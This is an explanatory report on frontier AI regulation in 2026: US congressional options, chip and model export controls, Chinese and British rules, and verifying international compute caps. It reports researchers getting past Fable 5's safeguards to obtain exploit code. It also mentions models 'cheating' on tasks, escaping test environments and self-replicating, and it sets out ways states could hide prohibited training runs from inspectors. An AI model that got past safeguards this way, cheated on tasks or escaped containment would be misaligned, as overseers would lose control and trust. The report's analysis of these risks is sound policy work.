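Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. Wiblin's early count gave them at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the result. The new majority therefore has more freedom to act on AI, but most of its members did not win because of that issue.

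### The votes a restriction would need

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats would need four Republican votes if every Democrat voted in favor. He thinks an AI bill could reach 60, and names Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have pushed for action.

The president's veto is a much larger obstacle. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the same count, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. Unanimous Democratic support may be realistic for incident reporting, but Warner's comment about a moratorium suggests it is not for a pause.

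Wiblin describes several ways around the veto. Congress could begin with measures that have enough support in both parties to survive a veto, which may include protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and kill switches. It could attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could hold up nominees for posts that deal with AI. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about what their companies are training and how much compute they use. Such testimony needs no new law and could recover some of the information that Biden's order was meant to provide.

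One of the popular measures could become a restriction. Wiblin suggests that Congress might require companies to secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. Many lawmakers who oppose a pause for safety might support one for security, and either would have the same effect on a training run. But companies that met the security standard could then continue, even if the next model was dangerous for other reasons.

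Another possible bargain would pre-empt state AI laws in exchange for a federal emergency power. Companies want one national standard, and Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws, so he might sign a bill that did both. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the Frontier Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws and keep the United States "the global leader in AI". Supporters of restriction might lose the states' power to go further and get in return a federal power that no Secretary of Commerce ever uses.

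Wiblin doubts that any of these routes would slow development enough. He expects Congress to pass a strong enough law only after another incident at least as shocking as those of 2026, and he wants people to draft it in advance. He is an advocate, and his view of how Congress would react is a guess, but it matches the CFR survey, in which most of the experts thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

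In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should pre-empt state rules. A new group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The Frontier Act, the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders-Casar bill had not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

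Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, perhaps in a different form. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thought it might win some Republican votes. It would avoid the argument about a new department and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it would have to distinguish AI that builds its own successor from AI that helps a human researcher write code. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

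## Restrictions adopted for national security

Rivalry can also lead governments to restrict a technology, if the purpose is to keep it from a competitor. Since 2022 the United States has adopted such restrictions far more readily than safety rules. Most of the restrictions apply to chips, but in June 2026 the government also required a licence before any foreigner could use two American models.

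### Controls on chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it normally refused them. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections but similar computing speed, which it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A second rule in October 2023 dropped the connection-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too.

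The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for densely packed chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, while Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 2,400. A training run that needs 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 67,000 H20s and much more electricity. The controls make large runs slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but they don't limit the size of the models those companies may train.

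The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened these rules. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that provided for case-by-case review and capped exports to China at half the volume sold in the United States. For training, one H200 replaces nearly seven H20s, so each H200 delivered weakens the controls considerably.

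Some chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A year later Congress questioned Jensen Huang about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy that could have let more powerful chips reach Beijing, according to the Associated Press. The hearings did not establish that any of those more powerful chips had reached Beijing.

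Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly targets this practice, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

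Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for an efficient mid-sized model, but hardly enough for a frontier run. Splitting a single training run across several sites with 700 chips each would probably not avoid the limit, because the run would link the sites and the limit also applies across linked data centres.

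### The withdrawn rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports country by country, it would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models no more advanced than the best open-weight model.

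The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, though some writers date the repeal to the 2025 announcement.

Under the rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to give such weights to a Brazilian company, but not to post them on a website where anyone in Beijing could download them. Export law generally exempts published information, an exception that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects to the constitutional protection of free speech. The exemption had little effect in January 2025, because no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the restriction would have lasted only while open models stayed behind, so developers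 in other countries could have weakened it. Once a Chinese company published a stronger model, American developers could have exported closed models at or below that level without a licence.

### Who limited the strongest cyber models

In 2026, developers and officials limited access to several models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government's role varied by case.

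| Model | Limit | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations only | Not required, but the White House later opposed wider access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | No foreign access without a licence | Required by the Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 approved customers at first | Requested by two White House offices |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Full cyber abilities for selected testers only | Voluntary review, with no known order or request to limit access |

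Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, and briefed the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). It shared the model with companies that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The objection seems to have delayed the expansion at most, since the group had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

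Meanwhile, officials were expanding their own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American government ones, already had it. The White House apparently cared more about who could use the model than about whether it should exist.

### The order on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models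 for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading another model. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the Stanford security expert Alex Stamos also said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order.

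Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department write to a company to say that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, the department had often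 sent such letters about chips, but never one this broad.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation names particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It is unclear whether sending a question to a model and reading the reply counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The government could reply that foreign companies use a model's answers to train their own models. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this is enough, because export rules let foreigners in the United States use ordinary programs even though they might, with much work, reconstruct the source code.

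A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires. Five weeks later, two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills with emergency powers over AI.

The department let some partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

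The Commerce Department's order was a restriction in the sense used here, because Anthropic needed approval to keep offering the models to foreigners. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that barred the use of its framework for mandatory licensing. The department used a different law, so the two orders did not formally conflict, but the promise of a voluntary system was weaker than it had seemed.

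### Requests after the order

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although Sam Altman said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model more widely in July. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026).

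The limits on GPT-6 Astra appear to be OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes them to the company's safety framework and mentions no government demand. The government reviewed the model beforehand, and Altman stressed that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). The government was also among the first testers with full access. The White House has not published its review framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials influenced the limits in private.

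According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they skip the voluntary review. His testimony is fairly good evidence for Conner's description of the system as "de facto" licensing, at least for closed models with strong cyber capabilities. No leading developer is publicly known to have refused a review since June, but developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate because the government is a large customer.

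### Could security powers serve safety?

Officials who learn to test models for foreign misuse can use the same skills to look for other dangers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that in 2026 the administration revived the idea of government review before release, which its own officials had once mocked. The June executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for choosing which models to review. A president who became worried about loss of control would therefore have evaluators, contacts at the laboratories and a way to act within hours. Mayer Brown adds that the department could replace private letters with a published category of controlled models, so every developer would know which models are restricted.

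But export powers apply only when something goes to a foreigner. A company could keep training a dangerous model and using it internally as long as only Americans and permanent residents had access, though this would be awkward for a laboratory with many foreign researchers. A model that escaped its developer's control would be just as dangerous if every employee were American. A safety restriction would therefore need a different law, even if the same officials enforced it.

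The process is also a poor model for a permanent rule. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Without published criteria, a developer doesn't know what to fix, and officials can favour one company over another.

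### Do the controls intensify the race?

Critics argue that denying China access gives it more reason to race. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that Beijing will see American companies' safety standards as a form of containment if the companies talk about catastrophe while calling for the United States to preserve its lead over China. Each government would then tie its AI labs more closely to the state. The essay also predicts that the Fable 5 episode will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington cannot switch them off.

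Similarly, a country that cannot buy the best chips has to make its own, and its AI companies, most of which would have preferred Nvidia's, buy from domestic manufacturers instead. China was pursuing self-reliance in chips years before the October 2022 controls, but the controls probably made it more urgent. A separate Chinese supply would also make a future joint limit harder to enforce, because inspectors could no longer trace most chips through a few companies outside China.

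Selling H200s to China reduces the pressure on China to develop its own supply, but it also lets Chinese developers train larger models now. The sales may not slow the Chinese chip industry much if Beijing expects Washington to reverse its policy again. The case for controls is therefore strongest if the next few years are decisive, or if the United States uses the time it gains for safety work, which the chip rules do not require American developers to do.

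Limits on access to models probably gain less time than limits on chips. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, an American think tank, expected open models to match Mythos within nine months to a year. She told Chen and LaMattina, in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, that governments should focus on repairing software flaws faster. A delay of several months would still help with those repairs, so governments could do both.

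### Soft nationalisation

A government can control a laboratory's decisions without buying the laboratory, which some writers call soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review essay describes a likely sequence in the United States. First the state uses tests and reports to learn what laboratories are building. Then it requires its permission for some training runs or releases. Later it brings laboratories into classified work and gives them priority for chips and power. It would take over a company outright only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. According to the essay, the United States has started along this path but is not close to a formal takeover.

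Some American politicians have shown interest in going further. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Trump has raised the idea of public stakes in leading laboratories, and his administration already holds one in the chipmaker Intel. But nationalizing a laboratory would raise difficult questions about compensation and constitutional rights, and could drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

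Greater state control would make a limit easier to impose, because officials could tell a laboratory to stop, but they might not want to. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By June, according to reports cited in the essay, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that depends on frontier models for such work has a strong reason to restrict who else may use them, but also a reason to want more capable ones developed.

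## How China and the United Kingdom regulate

China restricts its AI companies, but no publicly known rule limits how large a model they may train. A common argument against an American cap is that China would never accept one. Chinese rules mostly govern what content AI systems may produce and who may receive the technology. In one respect they are stricter than American rules, because a chatbot needs official clearance before the Chinese public can use it.

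### China's approval of public services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and must register. In practice this requirement covers almost every general chatbot.

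Before launching a public chatbot in China, a company tests its own model and sends the results to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), where officials review them. This process is officially called "filing", but it works as prior approval because a company can't normally launch without completing it. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and later turned them into a national standard. The 2024 version has these pass marks:

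| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by blocking every question about Chinese politics or history. Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The rest cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights, and inaccuracy in fields like medicine. The document separately urges developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass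 mark for any of these.

A small chatbot therefore faces the same tests as a frontier model. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it internally without an assessment. Requiring approval before a public launch can cause delays, as it reportedly did for Baidu, but it would not stop the training runs that supporters of a cap worry about.

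China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. These rules, too, depend on how people use a service, not on the size of the model behind it.

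### A general law and a voluntary framework

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 and 2024 to send a draft to the legislature, but left it out of its 2025 plan. In its 2026 plan, it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 14 draft laws scheduled for submission is about AI (National Law Review, *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). In March the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). In November there was still no national AI law, and the state planning agency again promised faster progress (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

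Nobody outside the government knows whether such a law would cover frontier risks. Public comments have mostly concerned other matters. An economist quoted in *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, named ethics, algorithmic discrimination and data security as the main challenges.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, addresses the concerns behind Western proposals more directly. It discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the revised version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is non-binding guidance and contains no compute threshold.

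### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up sales, because other people can run the model without paying it, but this can still be worthwhile for a company that is catching up. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness won Chinese developers trust, users and brand recognition abroad. The shortage of chips is probably another reason to publish weights, since a developer without the computing power to serve the whole world can let users supply their own.

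The state also benefits from open models, which spread techniques among Chinese companies and reach foreign users without an export licence. Other countries also build their own systems on them. Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan and Singapore may want later versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which Beijing could tell the developers to keep private.

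China has also created an institution that could spread its models. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and the Chinese legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three weeks before ratification, the Commerce Ministry had promised members easier access to Chinese AI technology. This gives other countries a reason to join, but Beijing could also withhold that access.

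### Signs that Beijing is reconsidering

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), American models such as Mythos had made officials more anxious to protect Chinese technology. The limits under discussion covered both open and closed models, but might apply only to future ones.

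Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. His next point was about security and control, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The 2023 measures also promise "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two, though many observers took the speech as a decision in favour of openness. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the day before the speech. Within a day of its release, the model led a popular ranking for one kind of programming, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

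The first formal step came on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies could not export six of them at all and would need a licence for the other 17. For large models, the licence would cover the weights, source code and training methods of any model that met at least one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
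- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, so for now the other two tests would determine which models are covered. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A parameter test would cover large mixture-of-experts models that a compute threshold would miss, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with just under two trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it is very vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking.

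A model above these limits is treated differently depending on how it leaves China. The ministry explained the differences in a Q&A that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduced in full.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app or programming interface | No export licence needed |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
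| A foreign customer receives the weights privately | Ordinary licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Not covered |

The United States' June order on Fable 5 stopped foreigners from using a closed model whose weights never left Anthropic, whereas China would let foreigners use a controlled model but limit private transfers of its weights. Both countries regulate the publication of weights lightly.

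How lightly China would regulate model exports depends on the automatic licence, which the ministry says would in most cases let developers export as soon as they report. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether the licence would be just paperwork or a new way to control open models.

The licence could stay a formality for years, but once companies have to apply for it, officials could start refusing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply but has chosen not to.

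One proposed ban could matter more for safety because it covers AI that writes and adapts malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure. Colville lists escaping from test environments and self-replication among the abilities it measures. If officials applied the ban to general models with these abilities, a Chinese developer might be unable to publish one legally. That would meaningfully limit dangerous open weights, though the ban may cover only specialised hacking tools.

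The lists were still a draft in late November, but a requirement took effect at once for companies to register with the ministry before transferring any listed technology abroad. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing model weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that which activities companies must register is still unsettled. The draft may also speed up releases for a while, since developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

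### How seriously Chinese leaders take catastrophe

Some of the evidence suggests real concern. The Commerce Ministry said the October draft was meant to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from malicious groups. China presented an AI Safety and Development Institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* credits this network of organisations with advanced work on testing models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects the concern to grow as models improve. He says in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China will have to accept that some models will become dangerous.

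Other observers see the controls as ordinary industrial policy. China has mostly used its export list to protect technologies in which it leads, such as rare-earth processing, and to gain leverage over countries that need them. The October draft also covers 12 solar technologies, which don't raise fears about loss of human control. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, although Xi treats such protection as part of national security.

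In July, Webster argued in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government already had the power to limit open releases, so its failure to use that power suggested that officials weren't worried enough to do so. The October draft weakens this inference only a little, because it leaves most open releases alone. Official warnings restrict no one, and export controls mainly burden foreigners. A rule that restricted Chinese developers at home because of the risk of weapons or loss of control would be much stronger evidence of official concern, but China has not announced one.

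This doesn't prove that China would refuse a joint limit. It has never had to decide whether to match an American cap, because there is none. Its system for chatbots shows that the state can delay a product for months when it cares about the danger, so it could probably enforce a cap on its own companies. But in the two-state game, a state counts as holding back only if it slows frontier development, and China's controls on content don't do that. A Chinese cap at 10^26 would be weak evidence of restraint for now, since Chinese developers have not reached that level.

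### Britain's missing frontier bill

The United Kingdom has some of the world's best evaluators of AI models but few companies that build them. The main one is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan that July. It then postponed the bill several times, and its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list a bill. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the government turned instead to attracting American investment and aligning its business rules more closely with those of the United States. The theory of regulatory competition would predict this for a country that wants data centres and has no large AI industry of its own.

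A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a law could fill many gaps in regulation without restricting the development of frontier models. A regulator that protected people from discrimination or surveillance would mostly control how businesses and public bodies use AI, and it would need separate powers to stop a training run.

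### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute has also studied "cheating", in which a model breaks the rules of a task to complete it. Mondaq (2026) reports that the institute found cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

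AISI has no legal right to test models. Companies give it access voluntarily, and they can limit what it sees or how long it has. It can't block a release if the results are bad. The government initially gave it £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Companies still have reasons to cooperate, because they get expert testing that they would struggle to arrange themselves. But because AISI relies on their goodwill, it may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them.

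Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it first. This would add a safeguard and give the institute a firmer legal basis, without requiring the government to judge whether each model is safe enough to release. A company that objected could keep its model out of Britain, though most frontier developers have already accepted testing voluntarily.

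### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. It would also require the state to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, and to work towards an international prohibition.

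The bill defines superintelligence more by power over the state than by intelligence. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A brilliant scientific model that could not do this would be legal, while a narrower hacking system that could disable the police or the army might not be. The definition matches the danger quite well, but nobody could measure before training whether a system would meet it. The bill would therefore have to rely mostly on its controls on precursors, and their effect would depend on where officials set the limits.

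It is a private member's bill, meaning a member of Parliament introduced it rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law unless the government supports them or gives them time for debate. The government's response to a milder proposal suggests it will do neither. Members of the House of Lords wanted to amend a cyber security bill so that a minister could, as a last resort, order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

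That is true of systems abroad, but it is a weak objection to the amendments. If a dangerous AI agent were running in a British data centre, shutting down the data centre would stop that copy. A minister might want the power to do this even if other copies were running elsewhere, just as a country closes its own airports in an emergency even though it can't close other countries' airports.

### What Britain can restrict alone

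Britain can control training on its own territory. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about 53 days to perform 10^25 operations. A British cap at that level would therefore apply to existing equipment, and the government could easily enforce it on a machine it pays for.

A cap would be less effective against DeepMind. Google could train the same model in an American data centre, and if Britain also banned DeepMind's London researchers from taking part, Google could move the work to California. Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue, and Google would probably still build the model. Google's threat to move is more credible than most companies' because it already has large laboratories and data centres in the United States.

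The government could also ban companies from offering certain models to British customers. This would reduce some harms at home, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help, but the British market is much smaller than the EU's, so developers would have less reason to change a model for it. Britain could not stop people from downloading foreign open weights, or a foreign criminal from using them against a British hospital. It would have to rely on better defences, and AISI's tests can help show where they are needed.

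British evaluations may influence other countries more than a British cap would. If AISI showed that a model had a dangerous ability, the American government or the EU could act on the result. But AISI would need access to the model early enough for the warning to matter, and the company or a foreign government would still decide whether to stop.

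## Whether states could restrict together

A state that would never cap its developers unilaterally might accept a cap that also bound its rivals. Such an agreement would last only if each side expected to notice cheating early enough to respond.

### What an agreement has to do

To remove the incentive to race, an agreement would have to set a limit that both sides measure the same way, and each side would have to be able to detect a breach in time to respond. A state that broke the agreement would have to lose more than it gained. The agreement would also have to deal with states that stay outside it, because developers could otherwise move their training there.

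Timing inspections is the hardest part. Suppose a treaty forbids training above 10^25 operations, and one state tries to train a model with 10^26 in secret. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would need more than nine months, so inspectors who came every six months would have at least one chance to catch the run. With 100,000 chips, the state could finish in a month, between two visits. The time between inspections therefore has to be shorter than the fastest prohibited run a state could manage, although a site with 100,000 chips is also much harder to hide.

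Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the two-state game at C = 3, a state gains 2 by cheating unnoticed and loses 3 if its rival notices in time and races too. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passes 40 percent. If the other members added a penalty of 2, such as cutting off chip supplies, that threshold would fall to 29 percent. These thresholds hold only if the rival can still catch up when it finds out. If a single secret run could give the cheating state a decisive advantage, the chance of detection would have to be much higher.

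### What inspectors could check

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) how monitoring might grow from rules that already existed or were being prepared that year. He starts with advanced chips. Each would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, and auditors would track the chips from owner to owner and check a random sample of them.

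An inventory can reveal that chips have gone missing or that somebody is accumulating a suspicious number. It misses chips sold before the registry began, smuggled chips, and chips that a state makes in undeclared factories. Even the optimistic tracing estimate given earlier left about a million leading chips unaccounted for. One percent of those, if they were as fast as H100s and in one place, could perform 10^25 operations in about a month. An inventory also doesn't record what the chips are doing.

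Power use can reveal a large undeclared site. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and no state could hide that from satellites. Smaller sites are easier to disguise as ordinary industry. Power records may also help to distinguish training from other work. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together for one another's results, so the site's power use rises and falls. Serving customers uses power more steadily. But an operator could even out the swings with batteries or pointless calculations.

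Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, look at how cables connect them, and check that nobody has tampered with location trackers or other security features. They can't tell from the hardware which program ran last week. They also see only the buildings they are allowed to enter, so a treaty needs to let them visit undeclared sites, which states accept much less willingly than visits to declared ones.

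Reporting is meant to show how chips are used. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and large data centres would send regular, anonymised usage reports. In a check Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so a busy chip may just be serving customers. The challenge also can't reach unregistered chips.

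Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 work Belfield draws on, proposed a more demanding check. Chips would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and a verifier would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could confirm that a declared run was the size the developer claimed. It requires trustworthy recording equipment, which existing chips mostly lack.

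The checks are much stronger together than separately. To train a model at an undeclared site, a state would need chips missing from the inventory, a building that inspectors had not spotted in satellite images and a source of power that nobody questioned. Cheating inside a declared data centre looks easier, because the chips and electricity there are legitimate. A company could claim to be answering customers' questions while using part of the site for a forbidden training run. Only checks on how the chips are used would catch this, and those checks are the least developed.

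### Why states guard the weights

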